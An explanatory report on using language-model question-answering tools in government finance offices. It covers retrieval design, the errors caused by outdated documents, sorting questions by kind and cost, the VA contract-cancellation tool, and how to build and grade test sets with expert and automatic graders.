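# Language-model question answering in government finance offices: accuracy thresholds, human review and assurance before use

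## What the assistants do and which decisions they inform

Government finance offices have begun to provide staff with assistants, which are software tools that use language models to answer questions in ordinary language. These offices include finance ministries, tax agencies and the bodies that pay grants and benefits. Their staff ask about spending rules, budget figures and past decisions, and the answers inform payments, budgets and refusals. An office therefore needs evidence and independent checks to justify letting staff rely on the answers, which is usually called assurance.

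The following case is invented, but the rules in it are real. In early 2026, a finance official in a British government department is settling a dispute with a departing manager. The settlement would pay £60,000 more than the contract requires and includes a confidentiality clause. The official asks an assistant whether the payment needs approval from HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. The assistant answers that it doesn't, because the department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, can approve special severance payments below £100,000. The reply is well written and links to a Treasury document, and the official makes the offer.

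The £100,000 limit was real, but it had lasted only about four months. A special severance payment is money that a public employer gives a departing employee beyond any legal or contractual right. Until July 2025 every such payment needed Treasury approval, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury further eases controls on special severance payments*. The Treasury then let accounting officers approve many payments under £100,000, and in November it dropped that limit. A payment of any size still needs approval if it is "novel, contentious or repercussive", where repercussive means that it may set a precedent or create costs elsewhere in the public sector. Under HM Treasury's *Guidance on Public Sector Exit Payments* (2025), a confidentiality clause is enough to put a settlement in that category. The department should have had approval before it made any offer, even an oral one. The maximum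 penalty for a breach is five times the payment or £10,000, whichever is higher, so here it would be £300,000.

The same outdated passage can also cause the opposite error. An official with an uncontroversial payment of £150,000 would wrongly conclude from it that the case had to go to the Treasury, and would wait for approval it didn't need. The Treasury asks departments to allow at least 20 working days for approval.

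### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. It writes an answer a few characters or a word at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the question and the answer so far. This procedure does not check the answer against a rulebook. When the model lacks a fact, it may supply a plausible invention, such as a spending limit or a paragraph number, worded as confidently as a true one. Engineers call these inventions hallucinations. In a chapter on public financial management, OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* warns of texts that "sound highly authoritative but are incorrect", and concludes that finance specialists need to apply their own judgement to the output however much training a system has had.

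Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard way to reduce fabrication. The tool searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the passages and the question to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Tools for civil servants and tools for the public use the same design. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), for example, describes a public-facing chatbot that follows these steps.

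The Treasury's own staff tool, HERMeS, is a useful example because HM Treasury's record *HMT: HERMeS* (2025) describes its parts in some detail. Treasury teams keep their files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. A small program monitors a SharePoint folder and copies every change into a separate store. A second program, the indexer, turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together in an abstract space. The Treasury describes what the tool retrieves as "extracts", which implies that the indexer cuts documents into passages and makes a vector for each.

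When someone types a question, the search software looks for the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's vector. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. The best-matching passages, the question and the conversation so far go to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which writes the reply. HERMeS then adds links to the documents the passages came from.

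Searching by meaning usually finds passages on the right subject, but it is a poor way to tell which ones are still in force. The warning that severance payments can appear to reward failure appears word for word in HM Treasury's 2021 and July 2025 guidance and in the November text that replaced the latter. If a folder holds all three, they will all match the official's question closely, and the model may write its answer from any of them unless the developers have added a date filter or someone has deleted the old files. HERMeS draws only on SharePoint and has no access to public sources. A team that saved a copy of the guidance in July would still have that copy in December, because the mirroring program copies from the folder, not the Treasury's website.

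Faithfulness and accuracy therefore need separate names. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, whether or not those passages are right. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the tool answers correctly under a stated grading rule. The reply about the £60,000 settlement was wrong, even though it could have been fully faithful to the July document.

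It also matters whether an answer contains everything the person needs to act correctly. HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance*, updated in August 2026, lists what makes a severance payment novel, contentious or repercussive. It includes two conditions missing from the list in the November severance guidance, namely that the payment covers a loss a court would be unlikely to award and that it exceeds the most likely award. An assistant that retrieved only the severance guidance would give genuine conditions but omit these two.

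### The rules for using HERMeS

HERMeS was a small system when the Treasury published its record in June 2025. It held 341 documents (about 150 megabytes) across 13 accounts, and 20 to 30 staff used it at least weekly. Each account belongs to one team and uses only that team's folder, which held about 26 documents on average. This protects confidential material, but two teams can ask the same question and get different answers, even when each answer accurately reflects that team's documents. The folders contain newsletters and emails as well as guidance and policy papers, so the model can receive someone's summary of a rule as well as the rule itself.

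The Treasury designed the tool to find information quickly in a large set of documents, answer questions from non-public Treasury material and query guidance. The tool was not designed to analyse data inside the documents, draft whole publications or decide whether a document is the one the official needs. The Treasury requires a person to validate the generated text against the source documents. The links make this fairly quick, and a reader who follows them should notice an invented limit or a garbled condition. But the official in the severance case could have followed the link, found the same £100,000 limit the assistant had given, and gone ahead. The official would have caught that error only by checking whether the document was still in force.

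HERMeS is therefore a decision-support tool that informs a named official, who makes the decision. Other finance offices have adopted the same position. Emma Reynolds (2025), in *Treasury: Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the Treasury instructs its staff to use such tools to help with their work, not to replace colleagues in decisions. *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valdez, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has told employees not to use generative AI to make binding determinations. Under this arrangement the official is responsible for the decision however much they depend on the tool, and an official who has no other source for the rule depends on it entirely.

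### Four kinds of question

Finance staff mostly ask the assistants to find a rule, find a figure, apply a rule to a case, or make a judgement. How much can go wrong depends a good deal on which of these they ask for.

Finding a rule means locating something that a document already states. For example, an official who wants to send a citizen a small sum as an apology for an administrative mistake might ask how much the department may pay on its own authority. The Delegated Authority Guidance sets a limit of £500 for one-off payments of this kind. Its next section covers compensation, where the department accepts a legal liability or a strong moral obligation. Departments may pay compensation up to their own delegated limits if the case meets certain conditions. The two passages share much of their vocabulary, and if the assistant answers from the compensation passage, the official could wrongly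 send £2,000.

When an assistant looks up a figure, the answer is only correct for a particular year, definition and stage of the budget. Suppose a department pays £120,000 in March 2027 for a software subscription that runs from April. An official preparing the accounts asks what the department spent on the subscription in 2026–27, a financial year that ends in March. The assistant finds the payment and reports £120,000. The amount is right, but HM Treasury requires departments to record a cost in the correct period even when they pay early. This service belongs to 2027–28, so the figure goes into the wrong budget line. Sivakumar, a budget officer at Australia's Department of Finance who built an assistant on ten years of budget papers, found the same difficulty for users, who have to know what each budget paper is for before the answers make sense.

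To apply a rule to a case, the assistant needs the text of the rule, the facts of the case and often an exception. For example, a small charity might ask a grant office for its first instalment before the work begins. Under the general rule in the Delegated Authority Guidance, departments pay in arrears, and payment in advance is contentious. There is an exception for small charities and community organisations that may have limited access to capital, where payment in arrears would raise costs. An assistant that retrieves the general rule without the exception will tell the official to turn the charity down. Even with both passages, it still needs someone to supply information about how much cash the charity has. The result is a wrong refusal, which the office is unlikely to discover unless the charity complains.

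A misapplied rule does the most damage when an office applies it repeatedly. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, although it used no language model and the OECD describes it as automated decision-making rather than AI. From 2016 it compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with an average of their annual income from tax records, and treated the differences as overpayments. Many people earn unevenly through the year, so the averaging produced false debts. The scheme issued 470,000 incorrect notices, worth €775 million, without human verification. When staff use an assistant, a caseworker sees the answer before a letter goes out. But if the assistant gives the same wrong reading of a rule to every caseworker who asks, the resulting errors will all be in the same direction, whereas caseworkers' individual mistakes would vary.

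Other questions require judgement because no document contains the answer. Whether spending is novel, contentious or repercussive is often one of them. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), sent to all accounting officers in April, describes novelty as subjective to the organisation that spends the money, because buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but might not be for the Department for Transport. The accounting officer has to decide, and then defend the decision to the auditors and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, either of which may disagree. For example, a department might want to copy an unusual contract from another ministry, and an assistant might advise that the contract is not novel because the other ministry already uses it. That argument is plausible but insufficient, because under Treasury guidance an arrangement common in one part of government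 may still be novel in another. If the department signs without Treasury consent, the spending is irregular, and a large enough sum can lead the auditors to qualify the department's accounts.

A question of judgement can become a matter of applying a rule. The same letter lists spending that always counts as novel, contentious or repercussive, including any that involves tax planning, so the accounting officer does not have to judge whether those items qualify. The August 2026 guidance also sets numerical thresholds for parts of the test, such as whether lawyers put the government's chance of winning in court above 50%.

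The wording of a question does not show whether answering it means finding a rule, applying it or making a judgement. To answer "Does this payment need Treasury approval?", the assistant had to find the current rule and apply it to a settlement with a confidentiality clause. Without that clause, the official might still have had to judge whether the case was likely to attract public attention.

### Tools in use by late 2026

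HERMeS is no longer the obvious example of the tools Treasury staff use. In September 2025 Reynolds listed two general chatbots and one retrieval tool. In June 2026 Rachel Blake (2026), in *Treasury: Artificial Intelligence*, named Microsoft's Copilot and HMT-GPT, an internal tool built on Claude and ChatGPT. Blake did not mention HERMeS, but the question was about commercial chatbots, so the omission is weak evidence that staff have stopped using it. The change affects how far staff can rely on the answers, because HERMeS answers only from a team's own documents, whereas a general chatbot can also answer from its training data, with no source document to check.

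The UK tax authority, HMRC, has committed to internal assistants that look up operational guidance, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*. Computer Weekly adds that HMRC's version of Copilot lets staff ask questions about any internal information they already have permission to see. That collection is far larger and less organised than a set of 341 documents.

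In the United States, FedScoop reports that the IRS has already deployed a tool that answers employees' questions, and Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) describes new software agents for case summaries and search. GAO, the federal audit office, reports that the IRS's inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The inventory includes fraud detection and many other uses besides question answering, and 77 of the 126 were still in development.

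Tools for finding figures are at an earlier stage. Sivakumar's "Budget Bot" in Australia ran on public documents in a personal account and never became a formal pilot, partly because no team could own it. OECD's *AI Chatbot for Statistical Analyses of Fiscal Data* (2026) describes an Italian prototype for answering questions about published tax and municipal statistics. Its developers, who include the technology company SOGEI, name the reliability of outputs among their main difficulties. Researchers have also built KemenkeuGPT, an assistant for Indonesia's government financial data and regulations.

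Russia's finance ministry already uses AI for work closer to the decisions themselves. It uses the technology to examine spending requests and forecast revenue, has three pilots under way, and intends to build AI into its main work by the next budget cycle, Голубничая (2026) reports in *От тестов к практике* ("From Tests to Practice").

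## Choosing which questions the tool may answer

Before an office gives staff an assistant, it has to decide what they may ask it. The best starting point is the questions staff already ask, which can be found in emails to the central finance team, helpdesk logs and notes to policy leads. A few months of these records show how often each question comes up and who answers it now. They also include vague and half-finished questions that nobody would think of in a planning meeting.

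dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, which is not a finance office. dxw, a digital agency, worked on the project with a central team that writes guidance and answers regional officers' questions about it. Officers first judged a prototype's answers to old queries, then used an improved version on new queries for two weeks. The agency concluded that an assistant is most likely to help when the documentation is long, covers one subject and contains the answer, when finding that answer by hand takes a while, and when users know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The assistant could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it did find the relevant national guidance for experts who knew those circumstances.

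The account gives no error rates, so these conditions are based on the team's judgement, not measurement. The need for knowledgeable users is also a problem, because generalists would save the most time but are the least able to spot a mistake.

### Sorting by kind and by cost

The office next sorts the questions on its list by kind: finding a rule, finding a figure, applying a rule to a case, or making a judgement. Beside each question it notes the harm a wrong answer would do. This depends on the sum of money, whether anyone would notice the mistake, whether the office can undo the action, and how many staff will ask the same question and act on the same wrong answer. A £5,000 overpayment that staff find in the monthly accounts may do less harm than a wrong refusal of £2,000 that nobody notices.

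Each class of question then gets one of three marks. "Allowed" means the official who asked may use the answer after opening the source. "Allowed with review" means a second, named person who knows the rule checks the answer before anyone acts on it. "Refused" means the tool gives no answer and directs the official to someone who can answer.

The office should normally not allow the tool to answer questions of judgement, even when the sums are small, because reviewers have no document to check the answers against and the office cannot build a test with agreed answers. For other kinds of question, the office should choose between "allowed" and "allowed with review" according to how much a wrong answer could cost. The kind is often unclear from the wording, so the office should sort questions by what the official will do with the answer, and put mixed questions in the stricter class. Some uses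 also fall into legal categories that carry their own duties, however the office classifies them.

### Looking figures up in a database

Language models are an unreliable source of figures, even well-known ones. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper, that chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". An incorrect growth rate of 1.8% looks as plausible as the correct one, so a reader has to check the source to catch it.

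The IMF team's remedy is to have the model write a query instead of a number. If a grants officer asks how much the office paid a charity in 2025–26, the model writes a query specifying the payee, financial year and payment type. The database runs the query and returns the total, which the tool displays unchanged.

This removes invented numbers, but the model can still write the wrong query. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tested several baseline models on questions in English and Dutch. Even when the models were given the correct tables, their queries returned exactly the right result for only 3% to 12% of questions. A national statistics collection is harder to search than one office's payments ledger, partly because it can have separate tables for each year as municipal boundaries change. Still, these results are a good reason not to let a model write queries freely.

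A safer design uses a fixed set of queries that finance staff have written and tested, with blanks for the payee, year and budget stage. The model only chooses a query and fills in the blanks, and the tool shows these choices beside the result so that the official can see which year it used. The tool can't answer anything outside the set. Each query also needs a precise label, such as "cash paid" or "cost belonging to the year". Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that poor descriptions of data can lead even well-designed systems to the wrong series, units or period. Ordinary software should also do the arithmetic. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot*, the UK technology department's record of a staff assistant, describes a separate maths tool. If a figure exists only in a document, such as an old business case, the office can allow the question if someone reviews the answer.

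### Preparing the document store

When staff ask about rules, the answer depends on what the tool can retrieve, and a single outdated document can make it wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They gave models a genuine but outdated document for questions the models had answered correctly without one. Llama and Qwen, two openly available models, then switched to a wrong answer 30% and 37% of the time. When the instructions also told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, did no better on medical questions, where one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct answers.

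Staff tools probably resemble the version with instructions, because their designers want answers that come only from the office's documents. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so an office can prevent much of the problem by keeping its document store current.

Better search only partly solves the problem of telling old rules from new ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions and answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of changing documents, against 58% for plain retrieval. Even with version tracking, a single date for the whole document may not be enough. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that amendments to regulations often revise only a few key clauses, so one paragraph may have lapsed while the rest still applies.

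The office should therefore choose one authoritative version of each rule and leave out duplicates, newsletters and emailed summaries. Each document needs the dates it took effect and stopped applying, with separate dates for any paragraph that changed on its own. The end date should be part of the text the model receives. Ahmed and colleagues found that giving models the relevant dates made little difference, but stating when the old guidance stopped applying nearly solved the problem for large models. One large model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and another in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For the Treasury's old severance limit, "applied from July to November 2025" would be a much better label than "published July 2025".

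The office shouldn't delete superseded rules, because staff still need them for old cases. An auditor examining a severance payment from September 2025, for example, needs the £100,000 limit that applied then, although it would mislead an official handling a payment today. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions about German statutes, including tax law. The models applied repealed rules to new cases and new rules to old ones. Web search improved answers unevenly and tended to favour recent law. The most effective remedy was to extract the date of the facts from the question and search only the versions of the law in force on that date. A language model generated the questions and experts validated them, so staff may state dates less clearly than the test questions did. A finance office can use the same method by keeping old rules in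 a dated archive, outside the ordinary search.

Someone also has to keep the documents' dates correct. According to HM Treasury's record of HERMeS, each document's owner keeps control of it and was content with it at publication. The record lists no data cleaning. The owner's approval covers the document as it stood at publication, but a rule can change the following week. A document should go into the store only if someone owns it, and that owner should have to enter an end date on the day a rule changes and confirm at set intervals that the document is still current.

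The tool also needs to apply users' existing access rights, as HERMeS does. It should do this before it retrieves anything, because once a confidential passage reaches the model, its contents can appear in the answer without the document's title. Restricted access can also keep the tool from finding an exception to a rule, so the tool should list the collections it searched.

### When to ask and when to decline

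The tool should ask a follow-up question when a missing fact would change the answer and the official can supply it. In the severance case, the missing fact was whether the settlement included a confidentiality clause. The office can write a short list of required facts for each class of question that involves applying a rule, and the tool can ask for any that are missing. For old cases, the list should include the date of the event.

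The tool should decline to answer when the question belongs to a refused class, when the search finds no rule in force on the relevant date, or when two current documents disagree. Ordinary software should enforce these rules wherever possible. For example, if the date filter returns no passage, the software can send a fixed reply without calling the model. Each refusal should name the person responsible for the subject and, if documents conflict, link to both.

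Declining a question has a drawback, since the official then either waits for a colleague or asks a general chatbot. An office should keep a log of declined questions and read it regularly. Repeated refusals on one subject may mean that the guidance has a gap or the tool's scope is too narrow.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to help decide which contracts to cancel. The tool did not answer staff questions, but its developer still had to choose what to ask the model and what to let it read. The developer, Sahil Lavingia, was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and had no experience of health care or government. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia started on March 17 and finished a first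 version the next day, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code.

The tool made two passes over each contract. It extracted details such as the supplier and total value, then assessed whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

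The tool reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes read an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica pointed out that the correct values were already in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors, but a rule that figures must come from a database would have prevented them.

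A database lookup still depends on someone defining the figure properly. The department's inspector general later found that a tracking dashboard, not the AI tool, had valued a $74 million contract at more than $21 billion, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). The department initially valued the contracts it ended at $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio's *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026).

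A deeper problem was that the main instruction called for information that contracts don't contain. The model had to protect "direct patient care" and mark for cancellation services "multiple layers removed" from care, or ones that the department's own staff could easily take over. On these grounds it flagged contracts for internet access. Whether VA staff could take over a service depends on who works there, what else they have to do and whether the department can hire, and it had a hiring freeze at the time. A stronger model that read every page would still have had to guess. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as easy to bring in-house.

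Sorting the questions by kind would have excluded this one as a judgement, along with similar questions such as which humanities grants to cancel. The department could instead have asked the tool what each contract provided, to which hospitals and until when, and left the decision to staff who knew the service. The tool would still have needed the whole contract, not just its opening pages, to answer those questions.

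The prompt also contained conflicting rules. It protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management" for cancellation, according to the full wording that Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints from ProPublica. Someone responsible for the rules could have resolved that conflict before the tool ran. When DOGE staff revised the prompt after earlier mistakes, they corrected only cases where it had flagged too few contracts. Estimating the harm from each kind of error would have drawn their attention to contracts flagged wrongly, because keeping an unnecessary contract for another month wastes some money, while ending a necessary one can leave a hospital without working equipment.

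One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The first pass had marked every field "not found", but the model labelled the contract "munchable" on the grounds that there was no evidence of clinical support. A rule to decline when necessary facts are missing would have prevented that label.

The department replied that staff had reviewed each decision. ProPublica reports that its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the experts responsible for the contracts. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations, and the department didn't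 say in its replies how many flags staff had overturned.

There is some evidence about how much time reviewers had, but it predates the tool. On February 21, 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, adds that the inspector general found the VA had generally complied with the rules for ending contracts. Those rules govern how an official ends a contract, so complying with them doesn't show whether ending it was wise. An office that marks a question "allowed with review" should record who will review the answers and how much time they will have.

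### A scope table for a grants office

The table applies these steps to an invented grants office in a British government department. The marks are starting points that the office can change after testing the tool. Past decisions require review because an earlier case may have depended on different facts, or the office may have decided it wrongly.

| Question from staff | Kind | Cost of a wrong answer | Mark | What the tool does |
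|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the charity's end-of-year report due? | Find a rule | Low: a reminder goes out on the wrong day | Allowed | Gives the date and links to the current scheme guidance |
| Which costs does this scheme exclude? | Find a rule | Moderate: many applicants may get the same wrong advice | Allowed | Quotes the whole list, including exceptions |
| How much have we paid this charity in 2026–27? | Find a figure | Moderate: the office may pay twice | Allowed | Runs a fixed query on the payments ledger and displays the year and definition |
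| Can this charity have its first instalment in advance? | Apply a rule | High: a wrong refusal may leave it short of cash, and the office may never find out | Allowed with review | Asks about the charity's size and access to cash, then gives the general rule and the exception |
| Must a charity return money left over from a 2023 grant? | Apply an old rule | High: the office may demand money it isn't owed | Allowed with review | Asks for the date of the agreement and searches the archive for the terms in force then |
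| How did we treat a similar late claim last year? | Find a past decision | Moderate: the office may repeat a mistake or treat charities unequally | Allowed with review | Links to decisions the official has permission to open, with the reasons given |
| Is this grant novel, contentious or repercussive? | Make a judgement | High: the spending may be irregular without Treasury consent | Refused | Links to the current Treasury guidance and directs the official to the finance lead |
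| Should we cancel this grant? | Make a judgement | High: the charity may lay off staff before anyone can reverse the decision | Refused | Links to the agreement and directs the official to the grant's manager |

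## Building a test from staff questions and grading the answers

The marks in a scope table are guesses until someone measures how often the tool answers each class of question correctly. The office measures this with a test set, a collection of questions with answers that experts have agreed on. It puts the questions to the tool, grades the replies and calculates the accuracy for each class. The accuracy figure depends on where the questions came from and what the graders counted as correct, so it means little without that information.

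### Collecting the questions

The emails and helpdesk logs that the office used to list its questions can also supply the test questions. The office should sample from them at random within each class, remove personal information, and otherwise leave the wording as it is, even where there are spelling mistakes or missing details. Questions that a project team invents tend to be clearer than real ones and to use the same vocabulary as the guidance, so the search can find the right passage more easily.

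Logs of questions sent to the central finance team contain too few of the easy questions that staff would also ask an assistant, because people write to the team when they can't find an answer themselves. Once a trial begins, the office can add questions that staff typed into the assistant.

A purely random sample would also include few of the rare questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Suppose 80% of questions ask the tool to find a rule and 20% ask it to apply one, and it gets 95% of the first kind right and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it gets 30% of the harder questions wrong. The office should therefore test enough questions of each kind to measure accuracy on each separately. If anyone needs an overall figure, the office can weight each result by how often staff ask that kind of question.

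One American test for benefits casework starts from caseworkers' mistakes instead. *SNAP_scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, contains 500 questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, as it operates in California and other states. The researchers took the frequency of each type of error from national data on benefit payment accuracy. Quality control auditors wrote question templates, from which the researchers generated more than 3,400 questions. The auditors then chose 500 that were realistic and representative, and helped edit them.

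A finance office could do the same with its audit findings. Because this method concentrates on known problem areas, the score doesn't estimate how often the tool would be right in ordinary use, so the office should report it separately.

### Agreeing the answers

Two people who know the rules should answer each question independently before seeing the tool's reply, because its fluent wording could sway them. They should then compare answers and settle any differences with the owner of the rule. For the SNAP questions, Gosciak and colleagues had at least two auditors review every answer.

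The office should record how often the two experts disagreed at first. If they gave conflicting answers to one question in ten, at least one of them was wrong each time, so their average accuracy was at most 95%. If the experts still can't agree on a question after consulting the rule's owner, it probably calls for judgement and belongs in the refused class.

For each question, the experts should list the points that a correct answer must contain and any statement that would make it wrong. For example, if the question is whether a small charity can receive its first grant instalment in advance, a correct answer must give the general rule of payment in arrears, the exception for small charities and the condition about limited access to capital. If the agreed answer is only "yes, if the charity is small", a grader may pass a reply that leaves out the condition.

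The experts also need to record the supporting paragraph and the date for which each answer is correct. Without a date, the test can become outdated. After the Treasury dropped its £100,000 limit on severance approvals in November 2025, a test that still used the July answer would have marked a tool wrong for giving the new rule. Whoever enters an end date for a document should therefore also find the test questions that cite it.

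### Questions the tool should decline

The test should include questions for each condition under which the tool should decline to answer. Other questions should leave out a necessary fact, so that the correct response is to ask for it.

An invented example shows why a test needs questions that the tool should decline. The test has 80 questions that the tool should answer and 20 that it should decline. Tool A answers all 100 and gets 68 of the 80 right. Tool B declines 18 of the 20, but also wrongly declines 10 of the 80, and gets 66 of the 80 right. On the 80 answerable questions, Tool A is slightly more accurate, at 85% against 82.5%, so an office that tested only those questions would choose it. That would be the wrong choice, because across all 100 questions Tool A gives staff 32 answers that they shouldn't use, and Tool B gives them 6.

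The office should count wrongly declined questions separately from wrong answers, which do more harm.

### Holding questions back

Developers improve a tool by studying the questions it gets wrong and changing its instructions, search or documents. After many rounds, the tool may do well on those questions without improving much on others. For example, a developer who sees the tool miss the exception for small charities can add an instruction to mention it. The tool then passes that question but may still miss the exceptions in other schemes.

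The office should divide its questions into a development set, which the developers can use freely, and a held-out set, which they never see. Someone outside the development team should keep the held-out questions and use them only when the office is about to decide whether staff may rely on the tool. Once developers have studied the tool's failures on held-out questions, those questions belong in the development set and the office needs new held-out ones. Two versions of the same question should go in the same set.

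Gosciak and colleagues keep another 270 questions out of their published dataset and supply them on request to users who worry that a model has already seen the public ones. Their dataset also marks which details of a question can change without affecting the correct answer, so users can generate thousands of variants. A finance office can vary names and amounts in the same way. If a tool answers the original question correctly but fails a variant, it probably wasn't applying the rule reliably.

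### Grading by experts

Strict grading suits answers that staff will act on. The grader marks an answer correct only if it contains every required point and no false statement that could affect the decision. Recording why an answer failed also helps, because a missing condition and an invented one usually need different fixes.

*Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model explanations of financial terms meant for the public. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defined 241 terms under three different prompts. Two experts at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, then rated each set of definitions on separate five-point scales for accuracy and absence of misinformation. For one GPT-4 prompt, 82% of the accuracy ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 96% of the ratings for absence of misinformation. This suggests that these definitions more often left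 something out than included something false.

Several of the FCA's graders found it hard to score consistently, even on this fairly simple task, and had to adjust their marks. A list of required points leaves less to interpretation than a five-point scale, but graders will still disagree about some replies. Two graders should mark the same sample independently so that the office can see how often they disagree. They also shouldn't know which version of the tool produced a reply, since they may expect the newest one to be better.

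### Grading by software

Expert grading is slow. If two experts each grade 300 replies at five minutes per reply, they need 50 hours in total, and developers may want to test several versions a week. Automatic grading makes such frequent testing possible, but some methods measure little of what an office needs to know.

The grading method that takes the least work turns the reply and a reference text into vectors and calculates their cosine similarity. Pujiono, Agtyaputra and Ruldeviyani (2024), in *Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Vector Databases for Chatbots in Public Services Agencies*, used it to test a chatbot for officials who advise Indonesian public service agencies on their finances. They wrote five questions about one finance ministry regulation, put them to four OpenAI models, and compared the replies with the regulation's text. They chose GPT-4 for the chatbot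 because it had the highest average similarity, 0.404.

That average doesn't show how many of the five answers were right. Most of GPT-4's narrow lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 0.372, came from a question about what a public service agency is. GPT-4 scored zero on the question about how long a joint operation involving land and buildings can last, although a correct reply in different words might also have scored badly. A reply with the wrong number of years could look almost identical to a correct one.

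In the FCA study, Ahmed and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a definition's similarity to the reference and the total score that human graders gave it. Similarity was weakly linked to accuracy alone, with a rise of 0.1 in similarity associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a good accuracy rating. In 15 cases, graders gave a definition at least 19 points out of 20 even though its similarity was in the lowest tenth.

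A better method is to give a second language model the question, the agreed answer and the tool's reply, and ask it to grade the reply. It can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently and check each required point. But it may pass a fluent reply that leaves out a condition. If the same model wrote the reply, it may repeat its mistake when grading.

To check whether the model's grades are good enough, experts need to grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose they grade 200 without seeing the model's grades, and find 160 right and 40 wrong. If the model passes 152 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, it agrees with the experts on 176 answers, or 88%.

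Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both the experts and the model pass most replies. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts pass 80% of replies and the model passes 84%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704. The observed agreement is 0.88, which gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

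For a finance office, the 16 wrong answers that the grading model passed matter more than either summary figure. The grading model missed 40% of the errors, and at that rate a tool that got every question wrong would still score 40%. The office should check what those 16 answers have in common. If most of them omit an exception, it can change the grading instructions and repeat the comparison on new answers.

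Agreement between two experts is a sensible benchmark, since a grading model can't be expected to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. The office should repeat the comparison for each class of question, and again whenever it changes the tool or the grading model. Even a good automatic grader is best kept for development. Experts should grade the held-out set before the office decides whether to use the tool.

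### Measuring the answer and the search separately

Marking a wrong answer as wrong doesn't show whether the search missed the right passage or the model misused it. Ragas, an open-source package for testing retrieval-augmented tools, measures the search and the answer separately. In the table, "agreed answer" means the answer the experts wrote.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
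| Faithfulness | The reply with the retrieved passages | Claims in the reply that the passages support ÷ all claims in the reply |
| Correctness | The reply with the agreed answer | TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)) |
| Precision | The ranking of passages with their relevance | Sum of (precision at rank k × v) ÷ number of relevant passages retrieved |
| Recall | The retrieved passages with the agreed answer | Sentences in the agreed answer that the passages support ÷ all sentences in the agreed answer |

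In the correctness formula, TP (true positives) is the number of claims that appear in both the reply and the agreed answer, FP (false positives) is the number that appear only in the reply, and FN (false negatives) is the number that appear only in the agreed answer.

In an invented example, an official asks which costs a grant scheme excludes. The agreed answer lists seven: lobbying, entertainment, gifts, fines, recoverable VAT, loan interest and spending before the grant began. The tool lists six. Four match (lobbying, entertainment, gifts and fines), but the tool also includes vehicles, from last year's guidance, and staff training, which it made up. It leaves out the other three. So TP is 4, FP is 2 and FN is 3:

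correctness = 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.62

The retrieved passages support five of the six claims, because last year's guidance does exclude vehicles:

faithfulness = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

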